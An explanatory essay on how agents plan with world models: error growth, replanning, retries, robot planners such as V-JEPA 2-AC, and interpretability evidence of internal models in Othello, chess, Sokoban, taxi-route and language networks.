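Suppose the driver knows that the main road works 65 per cent of the time. There are also some back roads that each work 50 per cent of the time, but the driver's estimate for each one is equally likely to be 70 or 30 per cent.

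| Back roads considered | Average predicted success | Average actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 51.9% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 50.0% |

Considering more back roads makes the driver's chosen plan look better but turn out worse. With ten back roads, the driver almost always finds one estimated at 70 per cent and takes it. The search itself works correctly, since it finds the highest estimate every time.

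Janner and colleagues warn that a policy trained in a learned model can exploit the model's errors, so that the predicted reward far exceeds the real one. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences in such a model runs the same risk. In experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, Sokoban agents that compared every move and took the one with the highest estimate failed in a similar way.

Lobel and Parr show that if a model's estimate of every policy's value is within e of the truth, the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2e worse than the best policy. The gap can reach 2e because the estimate may be e too high for the chosen policy and e too low for the best one.

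One remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for plans of that kind, and to move it further if such estimates have been unreliable. A driver who knows that back roads generally work half the time should doubt an estimate of 70 per cent. Here the estimates contain no information about which back road is better, so the driver should lower them all the way to 50 per cent and take the main road.

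MBPO uses an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks that each learn from a different sample of the same data. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, so a plan is less likely to look good because of one network's mistake. However, the networks may all make the same mistake if the data are misleading. If the log of the driver's earlier trips left out the weather, a hundred networks trained on it could all predict that the bridge was the better route.

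### When better measurement barely helps

A more accurate model lets an agent plan further ahead, but how much further depends on whether small errors grow. Jeffrey Heninger analyzes an extreme case in an article for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In his idealized pinball machine, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the predicted point, it leaves in a slightly different direction because the disk's surface is curved.

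Suppose each disk has radius R, the gap between disks is at least L, and the ball is heading along a line that passes the centre of a disk at distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the ball's path therefore changes the angle by db / (R cos θ), which is at least db / R. The bounce doubles the error in the angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its path is off by at least

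`2 × L × db / R`

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm between them, each bounce makes the error at least five times as large. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the starting position more precisely would make the starting velocity less certain.

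More accurate measurement adds only a few bounces to the prediction. An instrument ten times as accurate adds ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces. A millionfold improvement, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) finds the same pattern in a simple equation that squares each second's value and subtracts 1.9 to get the next. If the starting value is off by 10⁻¹⁰, predictions hold for 49 seconds. If the starting value is a million times more accurate, they hold for 74 seconds. The paper also cites weather research concluding that local forecasts can't reach beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data the forecasters have.

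Even in these systems, some predictions remain easy. The value in the equation always stays between −2 and 2, and a rough measurement is enough to predict this. A plan that only needs the value to stay within this range is safe however far ahead it extends.

In other systems, errors shrink over time. Suppose the driver puts a warm box of medicine in a refrigerator, and the difference between the box's temperature and the refrigerator's halves every hour. If the driver's estimate of the box's starting temperature is off by 8 degrees, the prediction will be off by 1 degree after three hours and by a quarter of a degree after five.

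New errors fade in the same way. If the model adds an error of 0.1 degrees every hour, the total never exceeds 0.2, because half of the old error disappears each hour. If errors neither grew nor shrank, twelve of them would add up to 1.2. If they grew fivefold at each step, as in pinball, the total would exceed six million. The accuracy of a model's one-step predictions therefore doesn't show how far ahead an agent can plan with it.

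A single journey can both absorb errors and magnify them. A driver on the way to a clinic has to catch a ferry that leaves at a fixed time. Reaching the landing a few minutes later than predicted doesn't change when she gets to the clinic, as long as she catches the ferry. But if she misses it by one minute, she won't get there until the afternoon.

Skilled pinball players mostly avoid the disks. Heninger observes that they catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to where they can catch it again. The driver can likewise leave for the landing ten minutes early, so that a slow lorry makes no difference.

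## Acting, checking and replanning

Leaving ten minutes early protects the driver against unpredictable delays. The driver can also watch the clock and the road, and change the plan when something goes wrong. Engineers call this *closed-loop control*, in which an agent acts, observes the result and plans again. In *open-loop control*, the agent carries out a fixed plan without observing the results.

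### Predicting several steps and taking one

*Model predictive control* is a standard way to use a world model in a closed loop. The agent observes the present state, uses its model to find the best sequence of, say, ten actions, and takes only the first. It then observes the new state, throws away the other nine actions and plans ten more. Engineers have run oil refineries and chemical plants this way since the 1970s.

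Suppose a robot arm has to reach a cup 40 cm away and can move at most 10 cm per command. One of its joints is stiff, so the arm covers only 80 per cent of any distance the agent commands, but the agent's model doesn't include this. An open-loop plan of four commands leaves the arm 8 cm short. Under model predictive control the arm is also 8 cm short after four commands, but the agent observes the gap and commands another 8 cm. This leaves 1.6 cm, so it commands another 1.6 cm, which leaves about 3 mm.

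The agent would do better still if it learned from the first result that every movement falls 20 per cent short. It could then command 10 cm to cover the last 8 cm and reach the cup with its fifth command. As Zhu points out, even an agent that can see the whole state may need its history, because past results help show how an unfamiliar environment responds.

To choose a good first action, the agent has to predict the results of later actions, even though it will probably never take them. Replanning doesn't make the agent look further ahead, so a driver who plans only half an hour ahead can miss a ferry that leaves in two hours, however often she replans.

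### How often to replan

Replanning takes time. Suppose the arm needs 16 seconds to observe and plan but only one second to move. On its way to the cup it passes between two rows of glasses, with 5 cm to spare on each side, and each movement may push it up to 2 cm off course. Two movements without a new observation could put it 4 cm off, and three could put it 6 cm off, which is far enough to hit the glasses. It can therefore replan after every two movements. Over 20 movements this takes 180 seconds, compared with 340 if it replans after each one.

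In general, the agent should look again before the error that may have built up exceeds what the task allows. The interval between checks can change along the way. The agent can quickly compare what it sees with what it predicted, and replan only when the two differ too much.

If people keep moving the cup, a plan that takes 16 seconds to make may be out of date before the arm moves, and a cruder but faster planner would do better. Replanning at every small change is also risky. A driver who reconsiders the route at each traffic report may turn back and forth between the bridge and the ferry until it is too late to take either. One remedy is to change plans only when the new one is better by a clear margin.

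### What a second attempt is worth

A plan of 50 steps that each work 95 per cent of the time succeeds only 7.7 per cent of the time if a single failure ruins it. Now suppose the agent notices every failure and can try the step once more, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The whole plan succeeds with probability

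(1 − 0.05²)⁵⁰ = 0.9975⁵⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

Retrying failed steps takes only 2.5 extra attempts on average. To do as well without retries, the agent would have to cut each step's failure rate from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

The result depends on three assumptions: the agent notices every failure, it can undo every failure, and a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is false.

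| Conditions | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No retries | 7.7% |
| The agent notices every failure and retries once | 88% |
| It notices 80% of failures | 55% |
| It notices half of failures | 26% |
| Five of the steps allow no second attempt | 69% |
| Half of failures have a cause that also defeats the retry | 26% |

Some failures are hard to notice because the plan still seems to be working. If someone at the depot loads the wrong box, the trip can go as planned, and the mistake is only discovered when the clinic opens the box.

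Steps that the agent can't undo deserve the most care. In the table's example, five such steps lower the chance of success from 88 to 69 per cent. Raising the reliability of just those five from 95 to 99 per cent increases the chance of success to 85 per cent. The same improvement to five of the other steps would add less than one percentage point, because a retry already fixes most of their failures. The driver should therefore check that the medicine is in the van before boarding the ferry.

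Retrying is nearly useless when the cause of a failure persists, such as a key that doesn't fit the lock. If half of all failures have persistent causes, then after two failures in a row there is about a 95 per cent chance that the cause is persistent. The agent should then look for the cause or try another method.

*VLA-JEPA* (2026), a paper on robot control, found that two policies trained by imitation, π0 and π0.5, did not try again after missing a grasp. It attributes this to training data in which nobody reopened the gripper for a second attempt. A policy trained only on demonstrations without mistakes has little chance to learn how to recover from them.

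*FoRe* (2026) added a system for recovering from failed grasps to two existing policies and tested it on a real robot arm with a suction gripper, over 40 trials per task. Average success rose from 48.3 to 70.0 per cent for π0.5 and from 26.7 to 51.7 per cent for VLA-Adapter. These gains are large but much smaller than the jump from 7.7 to 88 per cent in the calculation, because real tasks have fewer steps and some of their failures have nothing to do with grasping.

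### A robot that replans after every movement

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that uses model predictive control with a learned world model. The team at Meta built the model in two stages. They first trained a neural network to fill in hidden parts of a scene, using a million images and more than a million hours of internet video. The network predicts a compressed description of the missing part, not its pixels, so it can leave out details such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

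This network had not learned the effects of a robot's actions. The team therefore froze it and trained a second, smaller network on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The second network predicts the description of the next scene from the present scene and an action. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training didn't use any information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

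To give the robot a goal, a person shows it a picture of the finished task. The planner then looks for the actions a that make the predicted scene as similar as possible to the goal:

`E(a) = | P(a; s, z) − z_goal |`

Here z is the description of what the camera sees now, s is the position of the hand and gripper, P is the world model's prediction, and z_goal is the description of the goal picture. The bars mean the planner adds up the absolute differences between the prediction and the goal description.

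The planner searches with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws 800 candidates at random, keeps those with the lowest E, and draws the next 800 near them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again. In a speed test, planning each action took 16 seconds. With Cosmos, a world model that generates video, it took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates.

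Assran and colleagues tested the robot in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions without planning. The table shows the results averaged over the two laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
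| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per task, small differences can easily be due to chance. Chance probably explains why the robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

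The planner did less than a reader might conclude from the table. In the speed test, it looked only one action ahead. For picking and placing, people supplied two sub-goal pictures as well as the final one, and the robot worked towards the three in turn for a fixed 4, 10 and 4 steps. People had therefore already worked out that the hand must go to the object first. Assran and colleagues write that the task would need longer planning without these pictures, and that errors build up over longer predictions.

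The robot was also sensitive to the camera's position. When the camera can't see the robot's base, the model may misjudge which direction a command will move the hand. Every new plan then contains the same mistake, so replanning only partly corrects it. The team manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked throughout.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the sub-goal pictures. They trained a series of world models on 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. Given only a picture of the final state as its goal, their largest model succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts at grasping, 50 per cent at lifting and 27 per cent at picking and placing. They caution that the two systems are not directly comparable, but the low score for picking and placing fits the view that much of the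 earlier success came from the sub-goals.

Their simulated tests show where looking ahead becomes necessary. In one, a kitchen appliance stood between the robot's hand and its target, so the hand had to go around it. At first, larger models didn't reliably beat smaller ones. Zholus and colleagues suspected this was because the models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own outputs. After a final stage of training with ten-step predictions and sharper images, models trained with more computing power did steadily better. Those with fewer than 300 million parameters still left the hand stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

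The team also ran π0.5, which takes instructions in words, on the same real robot. It succeeded in 53 per cent of the pick-and-place trials, about twice the planner's rate, but in none of the lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suggest that it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data. A planner can pursue any goal shown in a picture, though a good imitator may beat it on a familiar task.

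A better model of what actions cause can make a planner succeed much more often. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) tested planners in a robot-manipulation environment called REALM, with at most 100 rounds of planning per attempt. A planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's network, succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time. Replacing only the part that predicts what comes next raised this to 58.3 per cent, and a new system that represents a scene as separate objects reached 86.1 per cent.

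### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

When a long task fails, either the plan or its execution may be at fault. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by giving language models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the total was 40 and the next word stood for −15, the new total should be 25.

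Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Looking up numbers and adding two numbers were each easy, but the models struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, possibly just because the text they had to read kept getting longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more errors when the earlier answers contained more errors. The largest models were almost perfect after a history without errors, but they too got worse after a history with many.

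Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. The imitator at the gambling machine made a similar mistake when it counted its own pulls as evidence about the best arm. Self-conditioning also undermines the retry calculation, which assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

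The reasoning models in this test, versions of Qwen3, didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce likely text, or the models may do better because they work out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning.

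Other remedies worked less well. When told to check their previous total first, some models improved at the start but ran out of room for text sooner, and others made mistakes in the checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped much more, but that works here because the running total contains everything needed from earlier turns.

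Removing an agent's history can also stop it from correcting mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) found that models need to break long tasks into parts to carry them out reliably. But a model that carries out each step with no memory of the others can't reverse its errors. An agent therefore has to keep enough of its history to notice its mistakes without repeating them.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. No model managed more than about six without written reasoning, and the leading models differed widely when they could reason in writing. The last column gives the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent.

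| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

All four models would score above 99.8 per cent on a test of single steps, so such a test would hardly tell them apart. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

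Adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, so success at it doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed runs from three more realistic tests by hand, and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, it is often debatable which step of a real task went wrong.

Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must set off the next. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. Its scores fell least when it used Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model run and revise its code. Checking may have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The models also had to work out how to build each scene, so these results, unlike Sinha's,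 don't measure execution alone.

### When the world can serve as its own model

An agent that can look again after every action may not need to predict much. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, because an internal model leaves things out and goes out of date. The robot still has to sense the right things often enough.

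Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors. One layer might steer away from obstacles while another made the robot wander. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so it needed no map of where the cans were and no plan for grasping one.

This approach suits tasks in which the present situation shows what to do next and mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a robot can move its hand to a visible target by repeatedly reducing the distance it sees between them, and engineers have long steered robots directly from camera images in this way. When V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one action ahead, it is close to Brooks's approach, although it still uses a model to compare possible actions.

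An agent has to look further ahead when the best next action seems to lead away from the goal. A hand that always moves closer to its target gets stuck behind the kitchen appliance, and a driver who puts B on C straight away leaves A at the bottom of the stack. Looking ahead also matters when important facts are out of sight, such as the ferry when the driver is at the depot, or when a mistake can't be undone.

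Brooks thought his approach could eventually extend to much more of intelligence. That is still disputed, and the 2025 paper *General agents contain world models* offers a formal reply. In practice, many robots combine the two approaches, using a slow planner to decide where to go and fast reflexes to stay upright and away from walls.

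## Finding out whether a trained system has a world model

Brooks knew that Herbert had no map of the office, because he had designed it without one. The designers of a trained network choose its overall structure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they amount to a world model. Researchers can instead work out what an agent must know from its choices, or change something inside the network and see what happens to its output.

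### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) answers Brooks's case against internal models with a theorem. If an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can set its goals and watch its choices can work out from them an approximate transition function for its environment.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake leaves it permanently stuck. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the landing, board the ferry, return to the depot", or a choice between several such sequences.

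The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent could reach a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 reaches it at least 54 per cent of the time. For any agent that meets this standard on all such goals, the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

`|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )`

The table gives this limit for an event with a probability of 0.5.

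| Sub-goals (n) | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even a poor agent must know a lot if its tasks are long enough. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent on tasks with 1,001 sub-goals must know the probability as precisely as a nearly perfect agent on tasks with 101 sub-goals.

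The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015. This is larger than P itself, so the agent's model may give the event a probability of zero.

For example, suppose an onlooker wants to know how often the ferry has room. The onlooker gives the driver the goal of trying to board ten times, after committing either to succeed at most r times or to succeed more than r times. The driver's first action shows which alternative he has chosen.

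If the ferry has room 70 per cent of the time, then in ten attempts "more than 6" has probability 0.65 and "more than 7" has probability 0.38. A perfect driver therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. An onlooker who has never seen the ferry can infer from this switch that the chance of finding room is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. The onlooker needs only the driver's first choice for each r, so the driver doesn't have to make the trips.

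A worse driver gives a vaguer answer. With a δ of 0.5, the driver could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The method requires an agent that can be given many goals. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, an agent pursuing one goal could follow any of 5²⁰ fixed rules for choosing an action in each state. Learning which rule it follows gives at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to determine the world's 2,000 transition probabilities.

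Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated world of this size. They trained agents on records of random actions, and agents with longer records learned to handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it does in the theorem. The method therefore seems to work for agents that are good on average but sometimes fail, at least in a small world.

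A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next state. Even if such an agent is perfect, an observer can learn nothing from its behavior about the size of any transition probability, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. A driver who prefers the ferry to the bridge might believe the chances of getting across are 0.9 by ferry and 0.8 by bridge, or 0.2 and 0.1, and would behave the same way in both cases.

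This distinguishes the result from the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model. Richens and colleagues object that, under the theorem, any deterministic policy counts as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state.

### What the theorem leaves open

An agent whose policy contains a world model in this sense doesn't have to plan with it. Suppose a dispatcher works out the best action for every goal in every situation and writes them all in a binder. A driver who follows the binder meets the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from his choices. But the driver predicts nothing, because the dispatcher has already done the planning.

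Richens and colleagues accept that their result shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also note that an agent can reach every goal in a fixed environment without knowing how variables that change at the same moment affect one another, though it may need to know this when conditions change.

The result is still a serious reply to Brooks. The theorem doesn't apply to Herbert, which did only one task, but a robot that could do almost any long task would have to contain a lot of information about its surroundings. Its designers would still have to get that information into it, even if they left out an explicit model.

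*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 101 sub-goals, the limit on the error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

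Cifuentes also found that simpler goals, with just two alternatives, are enough. An onlooker can ask a deterministic agent to choose between finding room on the ferry r times in a row and being turned away s times in a row, then vary r and s to estimate the probability of finding room. The error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

His extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it implies that an agent can have a model of its world even if every state looks the same to it and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs intelligence only for its first choice, when it has to judge which alternative is more likely to come true.

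The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer couldn't recover them from the agent's behavior. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might also make the result false. The extension is therefore weak evidence about robots that have to find their way through a real building by a deadline.

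In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) points out that different hidden processes can produce identical observations, so an agent's success alone can't show which one is real. He proves that the agent must remember enough to tell apart histories that lead to different predictions, but only where its tasks depend on the difference. This is close to requiring a belief state. For fully visible environments, Nayebi also replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with a limit on average failure, which makes the theorem easier to apply to real systems.

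*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind also assume the agent is a function from a known task to a policy. They recover the model by giving this function different tasks. The assumption doesn't fit an agent that first has to discover what situation it is in.

### Changing what a network represents

Researchers who have access to a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs, can look for a world model directly. They often train a *probe*, a small program that reads some fact, such as the position of a game piece, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed.

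In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small network called Othello-GPT had a world model. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The team trained the network to predict the next move from lists of moves in millions of randomly generated games. The training data included neither the rules nor pictures of the board, but the move the network rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. A probe could read what was on each square from the network's internal activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

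The team then altered the activations so that the probe read a disc as the other colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been relying only on memorised games.

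Othello-GPT only had to keep track of the present board, but a planner also needs to predict future states. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictions in the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network normally guides a tree search. They ran it without the search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network as it processed a single position.

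The team used puzzles in which the best first move depends on a strong follow-up after the opponent's reply. They changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for one square at a time into the original run. This made little difference for most squares, but for the square where the follow-up move would land, it often greatly reduced the probability the network gave to the correct first move. A probe could also predict the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy. Because the team selected positions where looking ahead helps, the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

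*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports longer plans in an agent that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent had learned by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Using probes, the researchers could predict from its activations which way it would later move across each square and push each box. As the agent did more computation, it extended and changed these planned routes and abandoned some that wouldn't work. When the researchers added the activations for a different route, the agent often followed that route, even if it was longer.

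Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns in the activations that correspond to recognizable ideas. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

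When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green" and chose earlier words that led up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, this kind of edit produced the intended last word about 70 per cent of the time. The model was therefore choosing the last word in advance and writing towards it, though only a line ahead. The researchers caution that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

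### Good directions and a bad map

A network can also do its task well while seeming to have a poor model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network learned to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise, and a third from random walks.

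The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each network more than 90 per cent of the time.

But legal moves are weak evidence of a good model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and picks columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

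They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one should be possible after the other. The random-walk network followed this rule only half the time, and the network trained on shortest paths only 10 per cent of the time. To draw a map that matched the random-walk network's routes, the researchers had to include impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. Adding random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a much more accurate map.

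They also made the taxis take detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest paths was therefore far worse at recovering from a wrong turn than the one trained on random walks. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on championship games failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues introduced detours, while one trained on artificial games made almost no mistakes. Expert games, like robot demonstrations without missed grasps, contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

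Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the random-walk network's activations and found a much better map than its routes suggested. They could identify the activations for nearly every intersection. In 200 tests, they changed the network's record of the taxi's position to a different intersection, and in 93 per cent of them the network produced a turn that was right for the new position. It never did this without the edit, and did it only 8 per cent of the time when they used activations for a random intersection.

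The network also represented the streets. After the researchers set the position and fed in a turn, the intersection whose activations grew most was the correct next one for 77 per cent of streets. The network represented the direction of the destination as well, in what the researchers call a goal compass. Setting it to north made the taxi head north. With the compass removed, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so representing the streets and steering towards a goal are separate abilities, even in a network that only predicts turns.

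The taxi drove down streets that don't exist because the network confused one intersection with another. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On an unusually long ride, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. In training, rides started 9 moves from their destination, but in the test that produced the bad map, half of them started 32 or more moves away.

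Beckmann and colleagues checked this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the success rate in their hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Much of this network's trouble therefore came from tracking its position poorly, even though its map was good.

A taxi that loses its place is no better for a passenger than one with a bad map, but the two faults need different repairs, and routes alone don't show which one a network has. The defence applies only to the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 per cent of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17 per cent in the one trained on noisy shortest paths, so the original criticism still looks right for those two.

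In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network had learned a law it could apply to a new task. They trained it on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fitted its force predictions made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems they used.

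The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning the law behind them. As with the taxis, though, a network can fail a test of behaviour and still contain useful information that it doesn't use for the new task.

The same follow-up found that networks tend to treat states alike if they allow the same next moves. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping alongside distinct patterns for each intersection, which suggests that it is not a shortcut that replaces a real model. The grouping also makes some errors less harmful. If the network confuses two intersections that allow the same turns, its next turn is still legal, and it often identifies its location correctly afterwards.

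### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack the world model that planning needs. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent that predicts how its possible actions would change an abstract description of the world and searches for the actions with the best predicted result. V-JEPA 2-AC follows this design.

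He objects that language models learn from text, and people seldom write down what children learn by watching and handling objects, such as how they move and fall. He also objects that the models produce one word after another, with about the same amount of computation for each, without first searching through possible outcomes. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

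The formula applies to a 50-step plan that a single failure ruins, so it no longer holds if the model can correct its errors. Reasoning models can review their work and spend more computation on a hard question by writing more. In the addition tests by Sinha and colleagues, models got much further when they could reason in writing. The rhyming experiment also shows that a model can choose a later word before it writes the next one.

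On the data, Zhu replies that text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Depending on the preceding text, predicting the next word may mean predicting what someone will do, what an action will lead to, or which action led to a known result. A language model could therefore learn about cause and effect without anyone designing it to. Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen this knowledge.

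Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network both acquired world models, which refutes the strongest version of LeCun's claim, that a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence can't acquire one at all. But a board of 64 squares and a fixed street map are tiny, closed worlds with exact rules, unlike a kitchen. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a language model that could reliably reach long goals would have to contain a good model of its environment, but it doesn't imply that any language model can reach such goals.

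A system can also have a representation without using it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues in which language models formed useful representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them when needed.

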